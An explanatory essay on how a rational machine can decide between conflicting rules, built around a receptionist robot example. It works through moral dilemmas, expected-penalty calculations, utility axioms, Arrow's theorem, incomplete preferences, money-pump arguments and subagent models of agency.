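# How rational machines decide when a situation demands contradictory actions

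## When one situation calls for two incompatible actions

An agent faces a conflict when it can meet either of two demands but not both. A demand is anything that calls on the agent to act in a certain way, such as a rule, an instruction, a goal, a value or a promise. Philosophers have discussed such conflicts since Plato, usually as moral dilemmas. Computer scientists can face them when they give a machine more than one rule.

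A receptionist robot might follow two rules, "do not break off a conversation" and "respond to anyone who arrives". If a second visitor walks in while the robot is talking with the first, both rules apply, but it cannot obey both. Engineers have put real machines in much the same position.

Suppose breaking off the conversation carries a penalty of 3, in some unit that covers annoyance and lost time as well as harm. Leaving the newcomer unanswered carries a penalty of 20 if the matter is urgent (a colleague has collapsed in the car park) and 1 if it is not (a courier wants a signature). The robot cannot tell which from the look of the person at the door, so let p be the probability that the matter is urgent. Nobody could work out these numbers from the wording of the two rules.

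The published case most similar to this one involves a shop worker called Andy. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, a master's dissertation on software agents, Joyce (2020) gives Andy six rules. One requires him to answer the phone immediately when a customer calls, and another requires him to attend to customers at the cash register between ten and eleven. Then the phone rings while he is serving someone. Joyce draws the rules as a graph, with a point for each rule and a line between any two that conflict. One of the graph's two lines connects the phone rule with the register rule. The other connects a ban on disclosing confidential information to employees of other companies with a duty to share information about a joint project with a partner company.

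### Conflict and contradiction

A contradiction is a statement together with its negation, such as "a visitor is standing at the desk" and "no visitor is standing at the desk". If the robot's camera supports the first and its floor sensor supports the second, one of the statements is false, and the robot should find out which. A conflict is a situation that calls for two incompatible actions, and it can arise even when everything the robot believes about the situation is true.

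Two obligations that cannot both be met do not by themselves form a logical contradiction. Suppose O stands for "the robot ought to", A for carrying on the conversation without a break, and B for responding to the newcomer now. The rules and the facts together give three statements: OA, OB, and "the robot cannot do both A and B". They do not include ¬OA, "it is not the case that the robot ought to carry on", which is the negation of OA. Even OA and O¬A ("the robot ought to refrain from carrying on") do not contradict each other as they stand, because O¬A and ¬OA are different statements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out. Deriving a contradiction requires further principles about "ought", and philosophers disagree over whether to accept them.

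This matters for a machine that reasons by classical logic, because it could derive any conclusion from a contradiction. The robot's two rules, which yield only two instructions, don't cause this problem.

The rules also pass a test of consistency that the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1980. She defined a set of rules as consistent if agents in some possible world could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. For these rules, that could be a world where each visitor to the lobby leaves before the next one arrives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts the definition as plausible but adds that it is no comfort to anyone facing a conflict. Defence lawyers, for example, owe confidentiality to their clients and candour to the court. These duties would never conflict in a world where clients did not commit perjury, but in the actual world some do. Payette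 (2017), who studies the logic of norms, makes the general point that a code can be normatively inconsistent without being logically inconsistent.

So the rules conflict only once some fact about the world is added. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) defines conflict between norms for AI agents. Two norms conflict when they give inconsistent verdicts, apply in overlapping contexts, and govern behaviours that are the same (a direct conflict), that are related by entailment (an indirect conflict), or that merely overlap (an intersecting conflict). Responding to a newcomer and breaking off a conversation are, on the face of it, different behaviours. But this robot has one voice and can respond only by breaking off, so every response is also an act of breaking off, which one rule requires and the other forbids. This is an indirect conflict,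 and it may disappear if the robot has a colleague at the next desk who can speak to the first visitor.

The remedies differ as well. Queloz (2025), writing on whether language models could use the coherence of truth to correct themselves, describes a detective who hears several witnesses tell a false story they have agreed on. Sooner or later, something the story implies contradicts a fact the detective has firmly established. The detective then knows that some of the testimony is false and can go back over the rest. The robot's conflict doesn't help it in this way, because however long it inspects its two rules, it won't find that either is mistaken.

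The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a rational person must believe that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but need not believe the same of ethical conflicts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*.

### Ignorance, haste and the demands themselves

Part of the robot's trouble is that it does not know how urgent the matter is. If it knew the matter was urgent, it could compare 20 with 3 and break off. If it knew the matter was trivial, it could compare 1 with 3 and carry on. Knowing this would settle which rule to follow, but the rules would still conflict because the robot could not obey both.

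Philosophers call a conflict epistemic when one demand takes precedence but the agent cannot tell which, and ontological when neither does. It can be hard to tell the two kinds apart. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student in wartime France who wanted to join the fight against the Germans but was also his mother's one consolation in life. Some readers think he only lacked information about whether he would make any difference to the war. Others think his two obligations weighed the same, so no forecast would have helped. The student's perplexity does not settle the question because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, not knowing which obligation prevails does not show that neither does.

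Lack of time is a separate cause of conflict. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) lists limited resources, including time and budget, as one source of conflict between an agent's goals. If Andy's phone rule did not include the word "immediately", he could finish serving his customer and ring back. Time also limits how long an agent can think. The robot could ask whether the newcomer's business is urgent, but asking is already an interruption, and the newcomer goes unanswered while the robot decides whether to ask.

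Other conflicts would remain however much time and information the machine had. Queloz describes the view of value pluralists, who believe that there are several irreducibly distinct values, and that these conflict "not merely because time is short or the world recalcitrant" but because of what they are. His examples include truthfulness and kindness, justice and mercy, and security and privacy. The robot would face such a conflict if its first visitor, a job applicant, asked how the interview had gone and the robot had heard that it went badly. Another hour and a full transcript of the panel's discussion would not obviously yield an answer that was both completely candid and completely kind. The second line in Joyce's graph is another example. If the facts about the joint project are confidential, Andy can never both share them and keep them back.

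A single rule can also produce a conflict. If the rule is "respond to anyone who arrives" and two people walk in together, each needing the robot's attention at once, the robot can't respond to both as the rule requires. Philosophers call such cases symmetrical.

The conflict in the basic receptionist case arises almost entirely from ignorance and haste, so the case is a poor example of a deep moral dilemma. It is still a fair test of the argument that follows, because that argument, if it works, applies to any two sound rules that happen to conflict.

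### The argument that logic is not enough

1. Each of the two rules is sound.
2. Both rules apply to the situation.
3. The robot cannot obey both.
4. Deduction from the rules and the facts yields both requirements, "carry on" and "respond", and selects neither.
5. So the robot must add something that deduction did not supply.

The five steps do not establish that even a perfectly logical agent faces a genuine dilemma here, or that only a creative act could resolve it. The steps themselves also need some care.

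One could reject step 1 by arguing that a sound rule would have included its own exceptions, as in "do not break off a conversation unless someone needs urgent help". But Olson and colleagues think it "difficult, if not impossible" to state all the exceptions to a norm in advance. People add them over time. In their example, a woman called Karli forbids an AI agent to share her medical records, then marries and tells it that her husband may know her prescriptions. That seems right about people, and the robot's rules can still be sound in the weaker sense that they give the right answer in ordinary cases. But if a rule holds only in ordinary cases, and an arrival in mid-conversation is not one, then the rule and the facts no longer strictly entail that the robot ought to carry on, so anyone who defends step 1 this way has to loosen step 4.

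Step 3 is true only of the acts being considered. If a nod counts as a response, the robot may be able to obey both rules.

Step 4 is hard to fault for an agent that uses standard logic and treats its rules as exceptionless. In standard logic, as Joyce explains, new information never overturns a conclusion that one has already reached. Once the robot has derived "carry on", it keeps that conclusion whatever it goes on to learn about the person at the door. The news that somebody is dying in the car park adds a premise and takes nothing away. (Logicians have also built systems in which conclusions can lapse. Joyce's example is a light in the night sky that one takes for a star, then for a meteor when it moves, then for an aeroplane when it flashes.)

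Step 5 does follow, but the "something" it requires could be just one more premise. If we tell the robot that arrivals outrank conversations, and reword each rule so that it applies only when nothing outranks it, deduction gives a single answer. An agent with an extra premise is still perfectly logical. The argument therefore shows only that these two rules are not enough to settle the case, which is a weaker result than showing that logic has a limit.

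The stronger result requires showing that no suitable premise exists. The philosopher W. D. Ross believed something close to that. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), he held that the general principles of duty are self-evident, but that judgements about what to do in a particular case are "not logical conclusions from self-evident premisses". When an act is right in one respect and wrong in another, he wrote, no principle lets us conclude whether it is right or wrong on the whole. In his view, we form an opinion and take a moral risk in acting on it.

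### Obligations that bind and obligations that win

"Requirement" in step 4 covers two things that Ross distinguished. A prima facie obligation is a demand that binds unless a stronger one overrides it. The all-things-considered ought is what the agent should do after taking every demand into account. Ross imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then found that he could prevent a serious accident by staying away. He would be justified in breaking the promise, but he would still recognise a prima facie duty to keep it. Ross apologised for the term "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be illusory, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation.

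If step 4 is about prima facie obligations, it is true but fairly weak, since it means only that the robot has two of them, and Ross thought that he himself was perhaps always in that position. If it is about all-things-considered oughts, it describes a genuine dilemma, in which the agent ought, all things considered, to do each of two acts but cannot do both. The two rules don't establish this, because in a genuine dilemma neither demand overrides the other, and the rules leave open whether one does. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind. The man's duty to return what he borrowed conflicts with his duty to protect people from harm, but he doesn't face a genuine dilemma, since almost everyone agrees that the duty to protect people overrides the other.

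An overridden demand may still require something afterwards, such as an apology, an explanation or a repair. This is called the remainder. If the robot turns to the newcomer, it owes the first visitor an apology and, when it comes back, the rest of the answer. A remainder does not prove that anyone did wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) allows that a person may do the right thing and still owe an apology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team over Belinda and afterwards encourages Belinda. The coach does this out of ordinary decency, since the choice involved no conflict of duties.

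### Where the views divide

The rival accounts of these cases part ways on three questions.

*Is the conflict real or only apparent?* Everyone agrees that the robot cannot obey both rules, but not on what it ought to do. Queloz describes two traditional ways of explaining the clash away. On a Kantian view, an agent is obliged to do only what is compatible with its other obligations, so whatever the robot has to leave undone was never a binding obligation here, or was at best a prima facie one. A utilitarian recognises a single obligation, to maximise utility, and would treat both rules as rough guides to it. Pluralists reject both accounts. The newcomer's claim on the robot also matters. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* holds that a person who must choose among equally needy people, and cannot help them all, faces no genuine dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on that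 help. A rule that tells the robot to respond to anyone who arrives seems to give the newcomer such a claim. Without that rule, a robot that was merely able to help would be less likely to face a genuine dilemma.

The robot could settle on an act in several ways. It might compare the losses from breaking each rule, in which case the choice depends heavily on p. It might follow a priority ordering of its rules. It might treat the current conversation as a commitment that a new arrival does not reopen. On the view that both oughts stand, nothing selects the act, so the robot simply picks one and deals with the remainder. It might also look for an act that nobody had listed. Freezing does not help, because a robot that falls silent breaks both rules and incurs both losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral theory can fail to guide action either by recommending incompatible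 acts or by recommending none. The robot's current rulebook fails in the first way.

*Does the selection need creativity?* Ross gives the best support for answering yes. He compared judging that an act is right to judging that a poem is beautiful, since nobody reasons logically from a list of a poem's beauties and defects to a verdict on the whole. But judging a poem is different from writing one, and Ross recommended studying the situation as fully as one can until one duty looks more pressing than the others. That takes attention and experience more than invention. Joyce's dissertation more clearly suggests that the answer is no. In its basic form, Joyce's method selects the rules an agent will keep before the agent starts work, so that it need not reason about them while on duty. A receptionist robot built that way would add nothing when the door opened. Somebody would have made the addition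 months earlier, and any creativity involved would have been the designer's.

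## Weighing every demand on one scale

The robot's designers could assign a penalty to breaking each of its two rules instead of treating the rules as orders. Breaking off a conversation would carry one penalty and leaving a newcomer unanswered another, and the robot ought to do whatever incurs the smallest total penalty. On this view, there is only ever one all-things-considered ought, and the robot seems to face a dilemma only because we are looking at the two penalties separately. Similarly, someone who wants shoes that are both good and cheap isn't torn between two duties when the good ones are expensive.

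In the receptionist case, the penalty for carrying on is 20 if the newcomer's business is urgent and 1 if it is not. If p is the probability that it is urgent, the expected penalty is 20p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 19p. The penalty for breaking off is 3 either way. The robot should therefore break off when 1 + 19p is greater than 3, or when p exceeds 2/19, about 0.105. If one arrival in twenty is urgent, the expected penalty for carrying on is 1.95, and the robot should finish its sentence. If one in five is urgent, the expected penalty is 4.8, and the robot should turn to the door.

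The threshold moves sensibly when the penalties change. Raising the penalty for an unanswered emergency from 20 to 50 lowers it to 2/49, about 0.04, while raising the penalty for breaking off from 3 to 5 instead increases it to 4/19, about 0.21. Two people who disagree about when the robot should interrupt can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about how often emergencies come through the door or about how bad it is to interrupt somebody. A log of past arrivals would help settle only the first question. The calculation also accounts for details that nobody wrote into the rules. If the newcomer is holding a bleeding hand, p goes up and the answer changes.

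This is a strong case, and one can accept it while admitting that something is lost. A robot that breaks off still loses the 3, and it should apologise if that would reduce the loss.

### Where the numbers come from

So far the penalties are simply made up. Why should a rational agent have any such numbers? The standard answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Carrying on is a lottery of this kind, with probability p of an unanswered emergency and 1 − p of an unanswered courier. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the theorem's four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems*:

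- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it prefers X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z in the same proportions, whatever Z is.
- Continuity: if it strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y in its eyes, and some other mixture of X and Z is worse.

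An agent satisfies all four if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent's preferences determine these numbers except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

This gives the robot's penalties a definite meaning. If a smooth afternoon has a penalty of 0 and an unanswered emergency has a penalty of 20, then a penalty of 3 for breaking off means the robot is indifferent between breaking off for certain and a gamble with a 15 per cent chance of an unanswered emergency and an 85 per cent chance of a smooth afternoon. For anyone who finds 15 per cent too high and chooses 2 per cent instead, the penalty for breaking off is 0.4. That is less than the penalty for ignoring a courier, so the robot should interrupt its conversation for everybody. Anyone who accepts no chance of an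 unanswered emergency, however small, rejects continuity, and no finite penalty can represent that view.

The theorem derives utilities from preferences, though, so it can't help designers who don't already know how they would rank every mixture of interrupted chats and unanswered emergencies. The axioms also provide no basis for choosing between rankings that satisfy them. In *Revealed Rationality*, a paper on testing AI systems for consistency, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) points out that an agent that passes every such test has some set of beliefs and some utility function, but that "both could be terrible". For example, a robot that puts no penalty on unanswered emergencies can satisfy all four axioms and still leave a colleague to die in the car park.

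The theorem shows that an agent with complete, well-behaved preferences can put every demand on one scale. Completeness assumes that the demands are comparable, so the theorem doesn't prove that they are.

### A compromise that no weights select

Designers often build the scale by scoring each option on each demand, multiplying each score by a weight and adding up the results. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how self-driving cars do this. Many times a second, the car's planner compares possible paths and takes the one with the lowest weighted sum of terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and according to Wang nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement about risk.

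Suppose the robot has three replies, and we score each by how well it serves the first visitor and the newcomer. Full attention to the first visitor scores (10, 0), full attention to the newcomer scores (0, 10), and divided attention scores (4, 4). If the first visitor's score has weight w and the newcomer's has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the first two totals is always at least 5, and no choice of weights selects divided attention.

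Yet the compromise is Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither of the other replies is better for one visitor without being worse for the other. If we plot the three replies on a graph, the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), and the compromise lies below it. *Divide and Learn* (2026), a paper on optimisation with several objectives, states the general result that a weighted sum can recover only those Pareto-optimal points that lie on the convex hull, which is roughly the shape a rubber band would make around all the points. If the compromise scored (6, 6), it would lie above the line, and any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

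A rule that maximises the worse of the two scores picks the compromise, since the worse scores are 0, 0 and 4. Engineers often use a related rule named after the Russian mathematician Chebyshev. They choose an ideal point, here (10, 10), multiply each option's shortfall on each score by a weight, and take the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are 5, 5 and 3, so the compromise wins, as it does for any w between 0.375 and 0.625.

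*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports this blind spot in machines that learn by trial and error. A learner with linear weights struggled to find the solutions that lay inside the line. A Chebyshev learner found several, but not all, of them and lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. A third learner did better by keeping a whole set of Pareto-optimal solutions instead of combining the scores into one number. It settled after 60,000 steps, while the other two needed more than 150,000.

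The alternatives also have drawbacks. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that fixed non-linear rules often make a robot's training unstable. Their method uses a sharp Chebyshev-type rule when the objectives agree and a smoother approximation when they conflict. Sometimes the blind spot hardly matters. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), which evolves the software that surrounds an AI agent, there was little trade-off to miss, because by the last generation of one search a single candidate was best on both objectives.

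Passing over (4, 4) may not be a mistake. A defender of linear weights can point out that the robot could toss a coin between its two extreme replies. Each visitor would then have an expected score of 5, more than the 4 they would get from the compromise. If the scores reflect the visitors' own attitudes to risk, both would prefer the coin.

The worse-score rule also violates independence when applied to expected scores. It ranks (4, 4) above (10, 0) because their worse scores are 4 and 0. If each is mixed with an even chance of (0, 10), the expected scores become (2, 7) and (5, 5), and the ranking reverses. The economist John Harsanyi proved a more general result in 1955. If each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the decision-maker's do too, and the decision-maker is indifferent whenever everybody else is, then the decision-maker's utility must be a weighted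 sum of theirs.

But the four axioms alone do not require a weighted sum. The robot could let the utility of each final outcome be the worse of the two visitors' scores. However the coin lands, one visitor gets 0, so the toss has a utility of 0, while the compromise has a utility of 4. This robot satisfies every axiom and picks the compromise. It gives up Harsanyi's condition about other people, since it turns down a coin toss that both visitors would prefer. Giving up that condition seems reasonable if one cares about how the afternoon ends as well as about everybody's chances beforehand, because the coin always leaves one visitor ignored. The example is therefore an objection to linear weights but not to using a single scale.

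### Norms that outvote each other

Suppose the designers don't trust anyone's scores and accept only rankings. They give the robot a third norm, "leave possible emergencies to a human", and a third act, paging the manager, who will end the conversation and take over the desk. Each norm ranks the three acts.

| Norm | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not break off a conversation | carry on | break off | page the manager |
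| Respond to anyone who arrives | break off | page the manager | carry on |
| Leave possible emergencies to a human | page the manager | carry on | break off |

The third norm ranks the robot continuing what it is doing above stopping, because a newcomer it ignores will probably find a human, whereas one who gets its attention will leave it to handle the emergency.

Suppose the robot compares its options in pairs and goes by the majority of its three norms. Carrying on ranks above breaking off under two of the norms, breaking off ranks above paging the manager under two, and paging the manager ranks above carrying on under two. Each norm's own ranking is consistent, but the majority ranking is circular. Whichever action the robot takes, there is an alternative that ranks higher under two of its three norms.

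The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that majority voting isn't the only method with a problem. His theorem is about voters, but it carries over to norms. It concerns any rule that takes two or more rankings of at least three options, in whatever combination they come, and turns them into one complete and transitive ranking. It asks three things of the rule. If every norm ranks one act above another, the overall ranking must do the same. The overall order of two acts must depend only on how the norms rank those two. And no single norm may get its way every time whatever the others favour. Arrow showed that no rule meets all of these conditions together. (A strict priority ordering of the norms violates the last one, because the top norm gets its way whenever it has a preference.)

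People who favour weighing have a good reply. Arrow's rules see only the order of the options, so they can't tell a norm that barely prefers one act from a norm that strongly prefers it. If the norms supply scores, the circle disappears:

| Norm | Carry on | Break off | Page the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not break off a conversation | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Respond to anyone who arrives | 0 | 10 | 7 |
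| Leave possible emergencies to a human | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 14 | 12 |

The scores agree with each norm's ranking in the earlier table, and breaking off wins. But doubling the first norm's scores makes carrying on win, with 23, and doubling the third norm's scores instead makes paging the manager win, with 17. Neither change alters any norm's ranking, or even the relative sizes of the gaps within it.

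So scores let the robot avoid Arrow's difficulty only if a point on one norm is worth the same as a point on another. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if we can measure how strongly each voter holds a preference but cannot compare that strength between voters. Interruptions and unanswered couriers could both be measured in minutes of people's time wasted. A common unit is harder to imagine when the robot has to tell a job applicant how the interview went and must give up some kindness to be more candid.

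### Pairs that no preference ranks

Robert Aumann thought the completeness axiom was "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and in 1962 he published a version of the theory without it. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes his remark and continues his line of work. The paper argues that, under suitable conditions, a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences that no single function could.

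An agent can choose between any two options and still have incomplete preferences. Thornley argues that an agent that sometimes takes X and sometimes takes Y isn't necessarily indifferent between them, because there are two ways to lack a preference. If you are indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot is enough to make you prefer it. You may also have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, but adding a dollar to the egg probably won't make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

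Wang applies this small improvement test to Sartre's student, who was torn between staying with his mother and fighting the Germans. Suppose the student learns that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. If his two options had been exactly equal, this should make going the better choice, but it plainly doesn't. The same seems true of the robot and the job applicant. If the designers have no preference between a frank reply and a gentle one, adding one more useful detail to the frank reply is unlikely to make them prefer it.

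Not everyone concludes that preferences can rationally be incomplete. Wang mentions a minority of philosophers and decision theorists who think that the student does have a better option but cannot tell which it is. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, a paper by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, discusses someone choosing between a career as a clarinettist and one in law. Either the person's preferences have a gap, or it is indeterminate what they are. Gustafsson argues that this difference is crucial to the standard argument for transitivity.

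In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Ruth Chang argued that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such things "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a hopeless painter. We can imagine a series of slightly better painters leading from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small improvement along the way made a painter who had been comparable with Mozart suddenly incomparable with him. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but the small improvement test suggests that neither is better and that they are not equal. The claim about small steps is the weak point of the argument, since on many scales small steps do eventually cross a vague boundary.

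Whichever account is right, an agent with a gap in its preferences still has something it can choose. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that arguments of this type need not reveal any problem for rational choice. They suggest that a problem arises only if the underlying relation is complete. The egg example shows why. If we treat every missing preference as indifference, the album is exactly as good as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, even though the egg with a dollar is better than the egg. Allowing gaps avoids this conflict, and the agent can take any option as long as it prefers nothing else on offer to it.

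The philosopher Isaac Levi worked out a stricter version in *Hard Choices* (1986). An agent with an unresolved conflict of values has several permissible ways of evaluating its options, and an option is admissible if it comes out best on at least one of them. If more than one option is admissible, the agent may turn to a secondary test, such as which option has the least bad worst case. Suppose the permissible evaluations are all the linear weightings. Of the three replies, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are then admissible and (4, 4) is not, because no weighting ranks it first. Even with the weights left open, the first test rules out the compromise before the agent can apply the worst-case test, which would have favoured it.

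Wang proposes something similar for machines, based on an analogy by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a conflicted person to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. The machine would contain several scoring models with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option highest, the machine prefers it, and if they disagree, it treats the choice as hard. In the receptionist case, suppose three models set the penalty for an unanswered emergency at 10, 20 and 50. Their thresholds are about 0.22, 0.105 and 0.04. All three favour carrying on below 0.04 and breaking off above 0.22, and they disagree in the band between. Most arrivals would probably still fall outside that band.

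Wang thinks a robot inside the band can hand the choice to a human, pick at random, or change its own objectives until it has a preference. People often change their objectives this way. Sartre's student might think hard, decide that he is above all a patriot, and become someone for whom the choice is no longer hard. Chang and Wang agree that deliberation can change a person's objectives even when it turns up no new facts. This change is perhaps the most serious candidate for the creative step in the argument about logic, since the agent adds something that wasn't in its values or in the facts. Wang knows of no technology that lets a machine revise its objectives this way, and doubts whether it would be wise to build one. The robot also can't ask a human to decide on every arrival, but it can pick at random without harm when the stakes are low. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is entirely appropriate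 for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

Gaps also cause trouble for machines that learn from what people choose. When companies train a chatbot, they commonly ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them reply "I can't compare them". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a perfectly rational person who must choose between incomparable options will be classed as irrational by the machine, because the person may pick one today and the other next week. The machine would then treat a feature of human values as human error. Tests on the machines themselves have the same limitation. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that most models scored almost perfectly on completeness, but a forced choice doesn't by itself distinguish a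 preference from an arbitrary pick.

### Paying a dollar for your own egg

Defenders of completeness argue that agents with incomplete preferences lose money. Arguments of this kind are called money pumps, and the best known is about preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson opens his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with a newly hired professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. The dean charges him $20 for each of three swaps, and the professor ends up back with contract A and $60 poorer.

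The version for incomplete preferences, which Thornley credits to Chang, has two steps. An agent owns the egg, A, and has no preference between it and the album, B. It also has no preference between the album and A−, the egg minus a dollar, but it does prefer A to A−. Somebody offers to swap the album for the agent's egg, and the agent, having no preference, agrees. The same person then offers to swap the egg back for the album and a one-dollar fee, and the agent agrees for the same reason. It now has A−, when it could have kept A by doing nothing, and it knew about both offers from the start.

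But the agent's preferences never required it to make either swap. The professor preferred each new contract to the one he had, whereas the owner of the egg merely had no objection to swapping. Gustafsson accepts this and calls the pump "non-forcing". He adds that it would work poorly as a swindle, since the agent might well stop after the first swap and keep the album.

Thornley goes further and offers a policy that makes the loss impossible. An agent following it never chooses anything that it strictly disprefers to an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent may keep the album, but it may not take the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its own preferences, assuming that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. In this example,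 a conflict would arise only if the agent strictly preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album, because the policy would make it keep the album. But the agent also prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, so by transitivity it would prefer the egg to the album. It would foresee that everything on offer after the first swap was worse than the egg, so it would never make that swap.

Gustafsson's answer is a cleverer pump, which has four offers. The agent starts with the egg.

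| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg minus $1 | it goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | egg minus $2 | it goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | album | it goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | album minus $1 | it keeps the egg |

Suppose that the agent has no preference between the egg and the album even when one of them is a dollar or two short. We work backwards from offer 4, where it might either accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the album minus $1, which is worse than the album, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the album. A cautious agent therefore accepts offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again the agent might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could then leave it with the egg minus $2, and couldn't get it anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So this time, on Gustafsson's assumptions, caution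 requires the agent to accept offer 1 and pay a dollar, even though it could keep the egg for nothing by refusing all four offers.

One of those assumptions, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that an agent's reasons at any point depend only on what it can still get, not on what it turned down earlier. Thornley's policy violates this principle because it depends on past refusals. If an agent with this policy had refused the egg minus $1, it would never accept the egg minus $2. It therefore doesn't need to guard against that outcome at offer 1, and the argument no longer shows that it must pay.

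The dispute therefore comes down to whether a rational agent may consider its own history when it chooses. Gustafsson argues at length that it may not. His principle is appealing because most of us have made the mistake of finishing a bad meal because we had paid for it. Thornley's policy doesn't make that mistake, since it uses the agent's history to break ties in a way that saves the agent a dollar. A robot that keeps a log of its refusals could follow the policy with little effort. The two are also arguing about somewhat different things, as Gustafsson's claim is about what rationality requires and Thornley's is about what we should expect of advanced machines. A machine that can avoid the loss by remembering what it refused has little need to complete its preferences, whether or not rationality requires it to.

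### A committee instead of a scale

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier described a different way for an agent with gaps in its preferences to avoid being exploited. In *Why Subagents?* he pictures the agent as a committee that changes things only by unanimous agreement. If one member prefers pepperoni pizza and the other prefers mushroom, each vetoes a swap away from their favorite, so the committee keeps whichever pizza it has. No single utility function describes the committee, but nobody can pump money out of it because it never accepts a trade that makes any member worse off. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any incomplete preferences without cycles, as long as the number of possible states is finite.

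On this reading, one member of the receptionist robot's committee represents the person at the desk and another represents the person at the door. The first member vetoes every interruption, so the robot keeps serving whoever arrived first. That is tolerable if the person waiting is a courier, but dreadful if it is someone whose colleague has collapsed. Giving every member an absolute veto protects the status quo far too much.

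Wentworth later changed his mind for a related reason. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker holds that we can expect a system to avoid certain losses, and the other replies that a competent system should also avoid passing up certain gains. A committee with vetoes passes up such gains. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with a co-author, David, illustrates this with another pizza example. John's utilities are 2 for mushroom, 3 for pepperoni and 1 for anchovy. David's, in the same order, are 1, 2 and 3. If they have mushroom and the only offer is anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and the offer is pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they can stay stuck with mushroom, although the two swaps together would have given them pepperoni, which they both prefer.

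John and David can solve this with a contract. Before any offers arrive, John agrees to allow mushroom-to-anchovy swaps and David agrees to allow anchovy-to-pepperoni swaps. Because one kind of offer may be much more common than the other, which would make the deal unfair, they make each promise binding only with a certain probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both gain. Wentworth concludes that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to fill them in, and that once they do, they maximise a utility function.

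The post acknowledges two weak points. Its committee members look only one trade ahead when they vote but far ahead when they sign the contract, and they need to agree about which offers are likely. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth considered only one rule for agents with gaps in their preferences, the short-sighted veto. An agent that looks ahead can see that anchovy leads to pepperoni and accept the first swap, mushroom for anchovy, for that reason, without completing its preferences. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley responded by treating the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that somebody will offer pepperoni for its anchovy, and expects to accept such an offer with probability q. Then the first swap gives it pepperoni with probability 0.5q and anchovy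 otherwise, and it can compare that lottery with keeping the mushroom pizza. If it still has no preference, it can choose either without making a mistake.

Thornley seems to be right that nothing forces an agent that looks ahead to fill the gaps in its preferences. But he concedes that it has no reason to keep them either. If the agent has no preference between two options and then acquires one, it will act on the new preference, and that act is no worse than the alternative by its old preferences.

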